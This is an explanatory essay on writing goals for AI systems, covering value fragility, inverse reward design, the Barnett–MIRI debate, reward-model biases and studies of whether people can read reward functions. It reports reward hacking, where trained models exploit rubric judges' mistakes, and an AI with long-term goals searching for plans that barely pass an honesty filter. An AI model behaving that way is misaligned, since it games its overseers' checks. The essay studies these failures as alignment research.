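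Honesty in this example works as a filter. The AI rules out dishonest actions and then chooses among the rest on other grounds, so it never searches for the most honest action. At the hospital, a rule against turning patients away would block the refusals under almost any sensible definition of "turning away". It might not block the plan that leaves patients in ambulances, because that plan is a borderline case. Carlsmith recognises that an AI with a strong long-term goal has a reason to look for plans that barely pass the filter. The rule's weight is also hard to set, because the goal can override the rule if the weight is too low, and the AI becomes uselessly cautious if it is too high.

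Designers could write some filters by hand, and a rough filter is safer than a rough target when few harmful plans lie near its boundary. But Carlsmith's optimism rests mainly on training. Current AIs learn concepts like honesty from human writing, though nobody can read such a concept term by term. He thinks AIs have applied these concepts fairly well in new situations. He also says relying on smarter-than-human machines with strange motives to refuse power seems "extremely dangerous", and he wants researchers to find an alternative before anyone has to rely on them.

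Yudkowsky now puts less weight on fragility. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says that the book doesn't emphasize the old thesis much, because with current technology "we're not likely to get that kind of close miss". His example of a close miss is an AI that cares about love, fun and novelty but not about music or freedom. People make this sort of mistake when they write the list of values by hand. He expects training to produce goals that look about right on familiar cases but have their maximum somewhere very different. If so, Grace may be right about close approximations but wrong to expect them.

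## The case for pointing to human judgement instead of listing values

A designer who is afraid of leaving something off a list of values can try instead to write a goal that refers to what people value and leaves the machine to find out what that is. Someone who doesn't know a friend's telephone number can write "call the number on her business card", and the instruction is right however long the number is. The hospital's managers could likewise tell their program to choose the plan that patients and staff would approve of if they understood it.

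Pointing to human judgement, or indirect specification, could keep a goal's description short even if human values are complex. Arbital suggests that a rule for working out people's values from evidence may be much shorter than a description of those values. It adds that, as of 2017, critics had immediately rejected every formal proposal for such a rule.

### What people would want if they knew more

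In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) distinguishes what people decide from what he calls their volition. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was, so giving him box A doesn't really help him.

Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent machine should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. The machine would start from detailed knowledge of people's minds, predict how their wishes would develop, and act where many people's predicted wishes agree. It would need less agreement to prevent an outcome than to bring one about. If the predictions were too chaotic, it would call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

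Anyone can read a one-sentence summary of this goal, but they can learn very little from it about what the machine will do. People today might not understand some of the predicted wishes, and would then have no way to check them. Yudkowsky wanted such wishes to count mainly as warnings against doing something. He also thought it hopeless to write the extrapolation as an ordinary program, so designers would have to teach it to a machine that was already generally intelligent.

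### A formula as evidence

A more modest proposal starts from a formula that a designer has already written. An engineer, Alice, programs a robot to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where possible. The robot does well on the maps of dirt and grass she had in mind, but then it comes to some lava. Alice never thought of lava, so her formula has no penalty for driving through it.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that the robot should treat the formula as evidence about what Alice wants, not as the definition of it. She chose the formula because it leads to good behaviour on the maps she had in mind. Those maps had dirt and grass but no lava, so the formula is good evidence of how she wants the robot to treat dirt and grass, but it is no evidence about lava.

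The robot considers many candidates for what Alice really wants. For each candidate w, it calculates:

P(w | written formula) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × V(w)) ÷ Z(w)

P(w) is the probability the robot gave w beforehand. V(w) is the score w gives the robot's behaviour on Alice's maps when the robot follows the written formula. β is higher the better Alice is at choosing formulas. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every formula she could have written, so a candidate doesn't become more likely just by giving everything high scores.

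Suppose Alice's map has two routes to the target (the numbers here are invented). One crosses eight squares of dirt, and the other crosses six squares, four of them grass. Alice's formula subtracts one point for every square and an extra point for grass, so the dirt route scores −8, the short route scores −10, and the robot takes the dirt route. If Alice doesn't mind grass, a formula that sends the robot along the short route would have been better for her, because she would score that route at −6. Suppose β is 1 and she could choose only between those two formulas. She would then write the one she did 88% of the time if she minds grass, and 12% of the time if she doesn't. A robot that began undecided should now be 88% sure that she minds grass.

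The robot can't learn how Alice values lava this way, because her map has none. Each route on the map gets the same score whether lava is worth −100, 0 or +100 to her, so all three values remain as likely as they were before.

Now the robot has to choose between a straight route of four squares, one of them lava, and a detour of nine squares.

| What lava is worth to Alice | Straight route | Detour |
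|---|---|---|
| −100 | −104 | −9 |
| 0 | −4 | −9 |
| +100 | +96 | −9 |
| Average | −4 | −9 |
| Worst case | −104 | −9 |

If the robot goes by the average, it drives through the lava, just as it would if it took Alice's formula literally. Uncertainty doesn't help unless the robot is also cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had it choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour. In their simulations, these robots entered lava substantially less often than robots that followed the formula literally. The method also worked when the robot had only 50 raw sensor readings per square and no specific lava sensor. It did worse when the formula relied on a program that had learned to classify squares as dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to find a simple way of scoring the raw readings that matched behaviour planned on the classified squares, and also work out how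 uncertain to be about that scoring.

This method would have helped the hospital. Both plans its managers had in mind treat 100 patients, so the program should conclude that their formula doesn't show how much treatment matters. A cautious program would then avoid a plan that treats only 40.

It can reach this conclusion only if the number of patients treated is among the things it considers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their method can't work well unless the candidates include something close to what the designer really wants. They also point out that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. They suggest that the robot should ask the designer when it is unsure.

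This approach is somewhat less readable. Alice's formula is as clear as before, but to predict the robot, a reader also needs to know which maps she had in mind, which candidates the robot considers and how cautious it is. Designers can write all of this down too, so readers can still inspect it.

### Barnett's argument

Neither proposal specifies where a machine should get a usable description of what people value. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that language models were starting to provide one, and that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger should therefore consider alignment somewhat easier than they had before.

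His argument concerns value identification, the problem of specifying for a capable machine which outcomes people value. A solution would be a function that people can apply to any outcome to get roughly the value an ordinary person would give it. A machine that merely understands human values isn't enough, because it might lie about an outcome or stay silent.

Barnett says that people at MIRI used to think it was hard both to write such a function and to get an AI to care about maximising it. As evidence that they thought the function was hard to write, he cites Yudkowsky's 2016 talk on why alignment is difficult, which includes a fable about programmers who give a machine the wrong utility function. He also quotes a 2016 paper in which Soares writes that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Soares's first criticism of the enchanted broom was also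 about what its goal leaves out.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, generally gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant, even when they literally said something else. Barnett thinks it matters that anyone can ask it about an outcome and read its verdict. He expected that people would soon be able to ask a more capable successor whether an outcome was good or bad, and use its answers as a value function about as good as human judgement. If so, the complexity of value shows that machines should learn values instead of having programmers write them in, but it is little evidence about whether alignment is hard.

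Barnett does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI expected AIs to be unable to understand them. He also finds the reply that human-level judgement is too low a standard inconsistent with Yudkowsky's earlier writing. The Outcome Pump essay describes what the wish leaves out as all the judgements that "you would make", which suggests that an ordinary person's judgement would be enough.

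### The replies from MIRI

In the comments on Barnett's essay, Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the hard part is getting values into a machine's preferences, and that their complexity matters because it means there is more to get in. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The bearings would be part of the machine if anyone could build one, but they are not the main problem. He makes the same distinction in his 2024 note on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, and adds that an essay about what AIs can't do would have used an AI as its example instead of the Outcome Pump, which isn't an AI.

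Soares agreed that most of the difficulty lies in pointing a powerful machine at anything at all, but he doubted that GPT-4 had solved the smaller problem of what to point it at. A person or a model can answer moral dilemmas well without being able to name something that stays good when a powerful machine pursues it as hard as it can. Soares thinks indirection is probably the right answer to the difficulty of describing everything good, but he would want the goal to refer to careful people rather than to a language model's picture of them, because subtle flaws in that picture could lead to very different results after a long process of reflection.

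Part of this dispute is about history. Yudkowsky is right that understanding was never supposed to be the obstacle. A 2017 MIRI research agenda, which Barnett quotes, says that it is not enough for a system to be intelligent enough to work out the intended goals. But Barnett had already made that point about understanding, and his quotations are good evidence that MIRI also saw writing the right objective as a serious difficulty. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to become so good at language so early. Barnett says that MIRI's current arguments matter far more than its arguments from ten years ago.

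The other dispute is whether a model that people can consult makes it easier to give a machine a good goal. If a machine pursues whatever goal its designers write, they have already overcome the difficulty Yudkowsky emphasises. The designers still have to decide whether the model's judgement is good enough to write into the goal, so Soares's doubt matters more for readable goals.

### Phone a friend

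One participant in the discussion summarized Barnett's view as the claim that a programmer can now point to roughly human values with a very short message, "and now call GPT and ask it what's good".

Someone replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is just as short. Nobody thinks phoning a stranger solves any part of alignment, and phoning a moral philosopher doesn't either. This is a good objection to treating brevity as the achievement. People could always have written a short goal that refers to a human judge, so a model has to offer something a person on the phone can't.

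Barnett's defenders suggested that a person on the phone would be less intelligent than the machine, would know too little about the decision, and would be too slow to consult at every step. They thought a language model built into the machine could share the machine's picture of the world and follow its reasoning as it happened. One participant compared this to calling someone as intelligent as you who is plugged directly into your brain.

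If the hospital's program compares a million plans and a person needs one minute to judge each, the judging takes almost two years without a break. A model could do it much faster, which would make it practical to use judgement throughout the search. But the speed doesn't make any single judgement better, and searching through far more plans makes the program more likely to find one that the model wrongly rates highly.

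Another commenter pointed out that the better a machine's picture of the world is, the easier it becomes to refer to anything in it, including bad goals. The goal people want then has an advantage only if it is simpler than the alternatives. This is a serious problem when training determines the goal, because training may settle on whichever goal is simplest. It's less of a problem when designers write the goal by hand, since they choose what it refers to.

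### What one line leaves unread

Suppose the hospital's managers take Barnett's idea literally and write:

U(plan) = the score from 0 to 100 that model M gives when asked how good the plan is

Every manager can see this formula, and it isn't missing a term for patients treated or for waiting in ambulances. But nearly all of its content is now in M, which is billions of numbers that nobody can read as a definition of "good". The managers understood the terms of the old formula and didn't know only which plan would win, but now they also don't know exactly what the main term means.

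Goals that point to human judgement are also harder to correct than written goals. If the model M gives a terrible plan 95 points, there is no faulty word to replace, and retraining M or changing the question it is asked may alter its scores for unrelated plans.

Reward models can contain preferences that nobody put there on purpose. A reward model is a neural network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores any answer, and developers use these scores to train chatbots. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten reward models on the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" It recorded each model's score for every possible answer one token (a word or part of a word) long. There were roughly 128,000 or 256,000 such answers, depending on the model. Models trained with similar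 goals ranked the answers quite differently. Words that refer to certain groups, including Jews and Black people, got systematically low scores, perhaps as a side effect of training the models to avoid harmful content.

One developer built two reward models from the same preference data. The one based on Gemma, a Google language model, gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while the one based on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom". Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, traced this difference to the original language models. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers from Gemma-based models included five words about relationships, such as "love" and "harmony", and none about individual achievement or freedom. Llama-based models averaged 3.67 words about relationships and 2.33 about achievement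 or freedom. When the researchers trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, the difference reappeared and was surprisingly durable.

So if the hospital replaced one version of M with another, its goal could change without anybody editing the formula. An auditor comparing the two formulas line by line would find no difference.

People can still examine a model by asking it questions, as these researchers did. But the researchers could test every possible answer only because each was a single token. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token answers, and a description of a hospital plan takes hundreds of tokens.

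### How well models judge ordinary cases

Barnett's forecast of roughly human-level judgement has held up well in tests of ordinary moral questions. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from people and models on 500 short cases, with three people judging each. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority of the people in 88% to 89% of cases. The people agreed with each other 88% of the time. This comparison slightly favours the models, because agreeing with a majority is usually easier than agreeing with one other person. On questions of justice, the three models matched the majority in 82% to 88% of cases.

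The researchers also asked people and models why they judged an action wrong, letting them choose from ten principles, such as harm, justice and keeping promises. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical choices), the average score was 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a person and a model. Machidon and colleagues conclude that agreement on verdicts can conceal different moral grounds. That's true, but people often chose different grounds from each other too, so the extra gap between people and models is fairly small. The three leading models scored 0.69 with one another, so consulting all three does not provide three independent opinions. The models' stated reasons may also differ from what produced their verdicts.

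Models differ more from people when they judge motives. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) examines cases where someone discloses information or stays silent. In one comparison, average character ratings from models and people correlated at 0.90 to 0.95. But on a six-point scale, models rated helpful motives 1.13 points higher than people did, and competitive motives 1.07 points lower. If a goal relied on a model's judgements of motives, those judgements would be too charitable by human standards, even though the model's overall verdicts looked right.

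Models can also be overconfident. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares how often judgements fall close to the boundary between two answers. The measure was 0.6 for people but 0.2 or less for the Claude 4.5 and GPT models, even in cases where the models disagreed with the human consensus. Not all models have this problem, as Claude 3 Haiku, which is older and smaller, scored 0.5. Overconfidence would be a particular problem for a machine like Alice's robot, which has to detect when it is uncertain.

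### Training against a model's verdict

A high rate of agreement on test cases is weak evidence that a maximiser will choose a good plan. Suppose a model judges hospital plans correctly 99.99% of the time, but one plan in every 10,000 is a terrible one that it rates as the best possible. If a maximiser uses this model to compare a million plans, about 100 terrible ones will share the top score, and it may choose one of them.

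*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses this as an equation:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

The score might be biased toward long or flattering answers. Training can raise it by improving quality or by exploiting the bias, and reward hacking occurs when training increasingly exploits the bias.

Several experiments in 2026 combined listing values with pointing to judgement. For each question, developers wrote a rubric, a list of criteria in plain English. A language model judged which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Anyone can read the criteria, but whether an answer meets them depends on the model's judgement.

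In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used this method to train a small language model to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also graded its answers to a separate set of medical questions. At first both judges' scores rose. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. The stronger judge makes mistakes too, but a constant bias in either judge couldn't make one score fall while the other rose.

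Yang and colleagues reduced the damage by dropping a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that a trick that satisfied one criterion wouldn't earn a reward every time. With this change, the stronger judge's score on the science questions still fell by 16 to 18 points. They could also have trained against the stronger judge, but it cost 20 times as much.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much a better judge helps. At regular intervals, they counted how many of the criteria newly credited by the training judge were unanimously rejected by three leading models.

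| Questions | Weak training judge | Strong training judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

This supports Barnett to some extent, since a judge that makes fewer mistakes leaves less for training to exploit. But the models being trained were fairly small, and a more capable model might find mistakes in the strong judge that they did not.

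Even with the strong judge, the rubrics were a problem because, like the hospital's formula, they were readable but left out much of what people wanted. In the medical experiment, the three leading models chose the trained model's answers for 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but chose the original model's answers for 78.4% when they compared them without it. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should contain, and only about 9% was for errors and other things it should avoid.

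The models detected the decline once they could judge the answers as a whole, which is a point in favour of referring to judgement instead of listing criteria. These overall judgements were reliable enough to expose the rubric's faults, but nobody in this experiment trained a model against them, and they might have developed faults of their own if someone had.

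## Can people tell from a written goal what it will bring about?

Anyone could have read those medical rubrics before training began and seen that about 90% of the weight was for things an answer should contain. Predicting that the answers would get longer and less accurate is harder. Several researchers have measured how well people make predictions like this by giving them a complete set of rules or scores for a small simulated world and asking what would follow from it.

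### Rules for capture the flag

Robotics researchers often write a robot's rules in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must be true and when. A rule might say that the robot must always stay more than one square away from every opponent and must reach the flag within the first 30 steps. Every symbol has an exact meaning, so researchers often call such rules interpretable. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this sort of claim. None had tested it on anyone except their own authors.

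Siu and his two co-authors tested this on 62 adults, 13 of whom knew formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems). Each person saw 30 combinations of a map and a set of rules for the blue team in a game of capture the flag where the opponents never moved. For each one, they had to say whether the rules guaranteed a blue win, whether no plan could satisfy the rules, or whether a plan could satisfy them and still lose.

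They were right 45% of the time. Random guessing among three answers would give 33%, but half the rule sets guaranteed a win, so answering "valid" every time would have averaged 50%.

People also tended to approve the rules. Most of their answers were right when the rules guaranteed a win, but most were wrong when the rules allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees did not significantly change accuracy. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

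These rules only allow or forbid plans, whereas a utility function scores them. But the reader's job is similar, because one overlooked plan can make either kind of text bad, even if it looks sensible.

An obvious remedy is to make people work through examples before they answer. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues tested this in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024) with 55 people and a similar game, where the only possible answers were "valid" and "invalid". One group just read the rules. Before answering "valid", the other two groups had to draw three winning routes that obeyed the rules, and before answering "invalid", one losing route that obeyed them. For one of these two groups, software checked that the routes obeyed the rules.

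The people who drew routes spent about twice as long on the task, but they were right 66% and 67% of the time, compared with 62% for those who only read, a difference that was not statistically significant. Three winning routes show that the rules allow a win, but they are no evidence that the rules prevent a loss. One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and looking for a way it could get itself caught.

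Hurley and colleagues did not find the bias towards approval again, so it may depend on the set-up. They suggest testing people whose job is to look for loopholes, such as lawyers and compliance officers. Most participants in both studies were new to the notation and had a single session to learn it, so trained inspectors might do much better. However, the rules for a real robot would be much longer.

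### Picking the right video

People did far better in an experiment reported in *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025). Fifteen people without AI expertise saw tables of scores for simple machines, such as a robot carrying a suitcase or a self-driving car that had to fetch a passenger and charge its battery. A table might give the robot 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase. They then watched three videos and picked the behaviour the scores would produce. They were right 91% of the time.

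Writing the scores was harder. When another 15 people saw a behaviour and had to write scores that would produce it, only 47% of their answers worked. In two follow-ups, with clearer videos or a different way of entering scores, 67% did.

Much of the high accuracy in reading is probably due to the tasks being very small, with four or five actions and no randomness. It likely also helped that the right behaviour was always one of the three videos, so people only had to recognise it. The hospital's managers went wrong because they never thought of refusing patients. They would have done well if someone had shown them the plans for hiring, rescheduling and refusing patients and asked which scored highest. People in the capture-the-flag experiments also had to think of the losing plan themselves. No one has run both kinds of test on the same task, so this explanation remains a guess.

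If people cannot tell from a formula what it will bring about, designers should show them behaviours instead. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes software that does this without requiring the user to read a formula. The user watches a robot's run and says whether it is acceptable, and the software discards every candidate formula inconsistent with the answer. The candidates can number in the millions at the start. But the answers cannot distinguish between formulas that give the same results on every run the user sees.

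### Four sensible numbers

Experience with reinforcement learning does not reliably prevent mistakes in writing reward functions. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 people who had studied or used reinforcement learning to write a reward function for an agent on a small grid. The agent's task was to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without being hungry. It could eat only at the food, and only when it wasn't thirsty. At every step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and the water was in a different corner from the food.

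The reward function consisted of just four numbers. People had an hour, and they could train agents and change the numbers as they went. Even so, 53% submitted a function that did not capture the task. One participant chose these numbers:

| State of the agent | Points per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

An agent that maximises its total points will stand at the water and drink for the rest of the run, even though each line looks reasonable and the best state gets the most points.

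A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, and the agent becomes thirsty after eating ten times. The agent earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 points walking to the food and 10 points eating, then loses 9 points walking back hungry and thirsty. The trip earns 3.7 points in 28 steps. If the agent stays at the water for those 28 steps, it earns up to 8.4 points.

Most participants (83%) made comments showing that they ranked the states from best to worst, but only 30% mentioned that the agent adds up its points over time. Booth and colleagues think this was the main cause of the mistakes. Someone who checks such a function line by line, asking only whether each number is fair, would also miss the error.

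The same four numbers can also be right in one world and wrong in another. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the functions worked as intended, compared with only 47% when they were in opposite corners. A reader who doesn't know where the food is cannot tell whether such a function is correct.

In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) used the same small world to test how well people read reward functions, rather than how well they write them. Eleven practitioners saw an expert's ranking of 12 runs by the agent, then chose which of two reward functions would better serve that expert. Given only the functions and the ranked runs, they chose correctly 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. More than half did no better than chance, though three got every answer right. One participant complained that it was "very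 hard to just look at the reward function" and predict what would happen.

These percentages probably don't apply to ordinary reward functions, because the researchers picked pairs they expected to be confusing. They also counted an answer as correct if the chosen function trained better agents, which depends partly on how easy the function is to learn from.

People chose correctly 93% of the time when they also saw a score for how well each function agreed with the expert. The score is the number of pairs of outcomes that the function and the expert rank the same way, minus the number they rank differently, divided by the number of pairs the expert has ranked. Ties need a small correction. In the paper's example, a driving function gives 10 points for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A trip with a 10% chance of a crash is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points,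 so the function ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather leave the car parked, but they would agree with the function on the other five of the six possible pairs, so its score is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or about 0.67.

The single disagreement is about whether the car should set off with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. The score counts every pair equally, so a score that sounds fairly good, like this one, can hide the disagreement that matters most.

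Calculating the score also requires someone to rank outcomes first. Twelve runs were enough in the grid world. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which studied a racing game, found the score reliable only with a larger set of comparisons.

The score also helped people who were setting the weights themselves. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners with advanced degrees to choose eight weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on weights chosen without the score touched down on the landing pad 20% of the time, compared with 63% for weights chosen with it. The groups had only five and six people, so the true size of the benefit is very uncertain. The researchers had supplied all eight terms, so the participants didn't have to think of any missing ones.

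### Would the car rather crash?

The best evidence that people can tell what a written goal will bring about comes from an audit of published reward functions for self-driving cars. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers, most from leading conferences and journals, and devised eight simple checks for reward functions. They studied ten of the papers closely, nine of which gave enough information to calculate the reward for particular trips.

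One check compares two outcomes that almost everyone would rank the same way. In one, the car stays safely parked, and in the other, it drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine functions gave the crash a higher score. This happens whenever the points for driving halfway outweigh the penalty for crashing.

A second check asks how often a car may crash before the function would rather it stayed parked. At the break-even point, where p is the chance of a successful trip:

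score for parking = p × score for success + (1 − p) × score for a crash

With the driving function above, this gives 0 = 10p − 50(1 − p), so p = 5/6. The function gives a parked car the same expected utility as one that crashes once for every five successful trips. If a trip is 10 kilometres and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 55 kilometres.

Even under the most cautious of the nine functions, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17 and still be rated acceptable. However, one function was for a racing video game, and a designer may have a reason to keep the penalty for crashing low early in training, because a car that can't yet drive well might otherwise learn never to move.

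The auditors found these flaws with simple arithmetic, without training a car. The researchers who wrote the papers could have done the same, and in principle so could their reviewers. But a readable goal is little help to outsiders if only part of it is published, and only one of the ten papers fully described the problem it had set its agent. The auditors had to write to the researchers behind the other papers for details.

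The checks worked because the auditors compared particular outcomes instead of asking whether the formula looked sensible. This also limits the checks, because although anyone who audits a self-driving car will think of crashes, the harder flaws involve outcomes that nobody thinks to compare. Another of the eight checks is whether the function unintentionally encourages bad behaviour, which *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls impractical to verify by hand for something as complex as driving.

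Software can suggest cases that people would overlook. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a program that searches for road scenes likely to reveal faults in a driving function. In one scene, the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles. An inspector who tested only the scenes that looked difficult could easily have skipped it.

### What a proof covers

A computer could have checked every rule set in the capture-the-flag experiments by searching for a plan that the rules allowed but that lost, because the researchers had written down exactly what counts as winning. Hurley and colleagues used winning as a stand-in for wishes that are harder to write down, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists".

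A proof covers only the property written down, within stated limits. Suppose an engineer proves that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. The program may still crash that way on larger inputs, and it may calculate the wrong answer on inputs of any size. So people still have to read the statement that was proved and decide whether it is what they need.

Hurley and colleagues quote the safety engineer Nancy Leveson as saying that nearly all software accidents "stem from unsafe requirements, not implementation errors".

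Proofs can still help people judge a goal. Suppose the hospital's managers ask for a proof that their first scheduling program will never choose a plan that treats fewer than 100 patients. The attempt would fail and could produce the refusal plan as a counterexample, even if nobody had thought of refusals. Such a proof covers every plan in the computer's model of the hospital, whereas the driving audit compared a few outcomes at a time. But the managers would have to realise that they care about the number of patients treated before they could ask for the proof.

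A goal written in plain English is still difficult to interpret. Developers of language models publish long documents that describe how their models should behave. These documents do not assign a number to every outcome, as a utility function would, and a model may not follow them. Two people can accept every sentence in such a document and still disagree about what it requires when two of its principles conflict.

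Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, measured how much of a goal is preserved in an English description. They had a language model read a reward function's code and write a very detailed description of it. A model then wrote a new reward function from the description. In a second method, a model used the same description to judge which of two imagined outcomes was better, and software fitted a formula to many such judgements. The table shows how well each result agreed with the original, on the same scale as before, where 1 is perfect.

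| Original goal | Written from the description | Fitted to judgements of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic rules, first version | −0.14 | 0.32 |
| Pandemic rules, second version | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin doses, first version | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin doses, second version | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Motorway traffic, first version | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Motorway traffic, second version | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Half the functions written directly from a description had little or no agreement with the original. Judging outcomes gave better results in five of the six cases, though the improvement for the first traffic goal was too small to mean much. This is consistent with the experiment with the three videos, though here a language model did the judging. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people could judge the imagined outcomes, some of which may be physically impossible.

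### A test with stronger planners

In all the experiments with human readers, the worlds were small enough that a patient person could have worked out the right answer. But the dispute about readable goals is mainly about machines that find plans their designers would never find. An experiment could test that case directly by keeping the goals the same and making the planner stronger.

Researchers could ask hospital managers to write a few hundred goals for a detailed simulation of a hospital, trying sincerely to get them right. This would produce natural mistakes rather than planted ones. Before any planner ran, readers would see each goal's formula, the list of possible actions and a description of the simulation, and say whether they would approve the goal. Planners of increasing strength would then pursue each goal, and a separate panel would judge the resulting plans without seeing the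 formulas. The researchers would have to count both the bad goals that readers approved and the good goals that they rejected, because otherwise readers could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

One group would only read the goals. A second would be professional auditors who had practised looking for loopholes. A third would also see the best plans a weaker planner had found for each goal. The third group matters most, because designers of a powerful machine will usually have weaker machines to test its goal on.

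If the third group kept rejecting the bad goals even when the final planner was much stronger than the one they had seen, that would strongly support the view that designers can correct a readable goal in advance. If the group approved more bad goals as the gap between the two planners grew, the pessimists would be right about the machines that worry them most. The hospital's managers made this kind of mistake when they repaired their formula to suit the old program and then bought a better one.

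## How much is lost when a written goal leaves something out?

If readers approve a goal that leaves something out, they could lose anything from very little to nearly everything they care about. According to the fragility thesis, the loss would be near the top of that range. A few mathematical results show what the size of the loss depends on.

The most reassuring result is a short proof by Sienicki and Sienicki. Suppose the score a written goal gives each available plan is off by at most ε points. The highest-scoring plan is then at most 2ε points worse than the best plan, because its score can be up to ε too high and the best plan's score up to ε too low. If the hospital's formula were never off by more than 50 points, the managers could lose at most 100 points.

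The limit has to hold for every plan, though, including those nobody has thought of. If we treat the hospital's patched formula as the truth, the version before the last two patches is exactly right about hiring, rescheduling and refusing, the only plans the managers knew about. But it overrates holding patients in ambulances by 390 points, so the program picks that plan, which is worth 600, over hiring, which is worth 800. The managers could not have found this error by checking the plans they knew about.

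### Two goods and one budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes goals that omit something a person values. In its model, the person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. All the attributes draw on shared resources, so at some point nobody can raise one without lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a goal that mentions only some of the attributes, and the robot raises its score on that goal as far as it can.

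Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the goal doesn't mention ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could score higher by lowering it a little and using the freed resources for something the goal does mention. Midas's wish left out food in the same way, and his bread turned to gold. They add that the result "may not even be suboptimal", which is easiest to see with two attributes.

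Suppose x and y share a budget of 10, neither can fall below zero, and the world starts with 5 of each. The goal includes only x, so the robot raises x to 10, which reduces y to 0.

| What people value | Value at (5, 5) | Value at (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 10 | 10 |
| √x + √y | 4.47 | 3.16 |
| x × y | 25 | 0 |

The robot does the same thing in every row. In the first row, one good fully replaces the other, as with two brands of flour, and people lose nothing. In the second, each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before, and people lose 29%. In the third, each good is worthless without the other, and people lose everything.

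How fragile values are therefore depends on how they combine. If a life that nobody experiences is worth nothing, Arbital's example of a machine that builds a good life with no conscious observer belongs in the third row. Leaving out reputation might belong in one of the other rows. A long list of values such as Frankena's isn't enough to decide which row applies, because it leaves out how the values combine.

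The loss depends on how much of a limited resource each attribute uses, as well as on how much people value it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a system recommends posts to users, and people care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, as in the table's first row, but their squares can add up to at most 100, so each extra point of an attribute uses up more of that 100 than the last. The highest possible total is 20, with 5 of each. If the system's goal mentions only revenue and engagement, and nothing can fall below zero, it ends with about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. On the way there, total value first rises and then falls.

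### Losses without a floor

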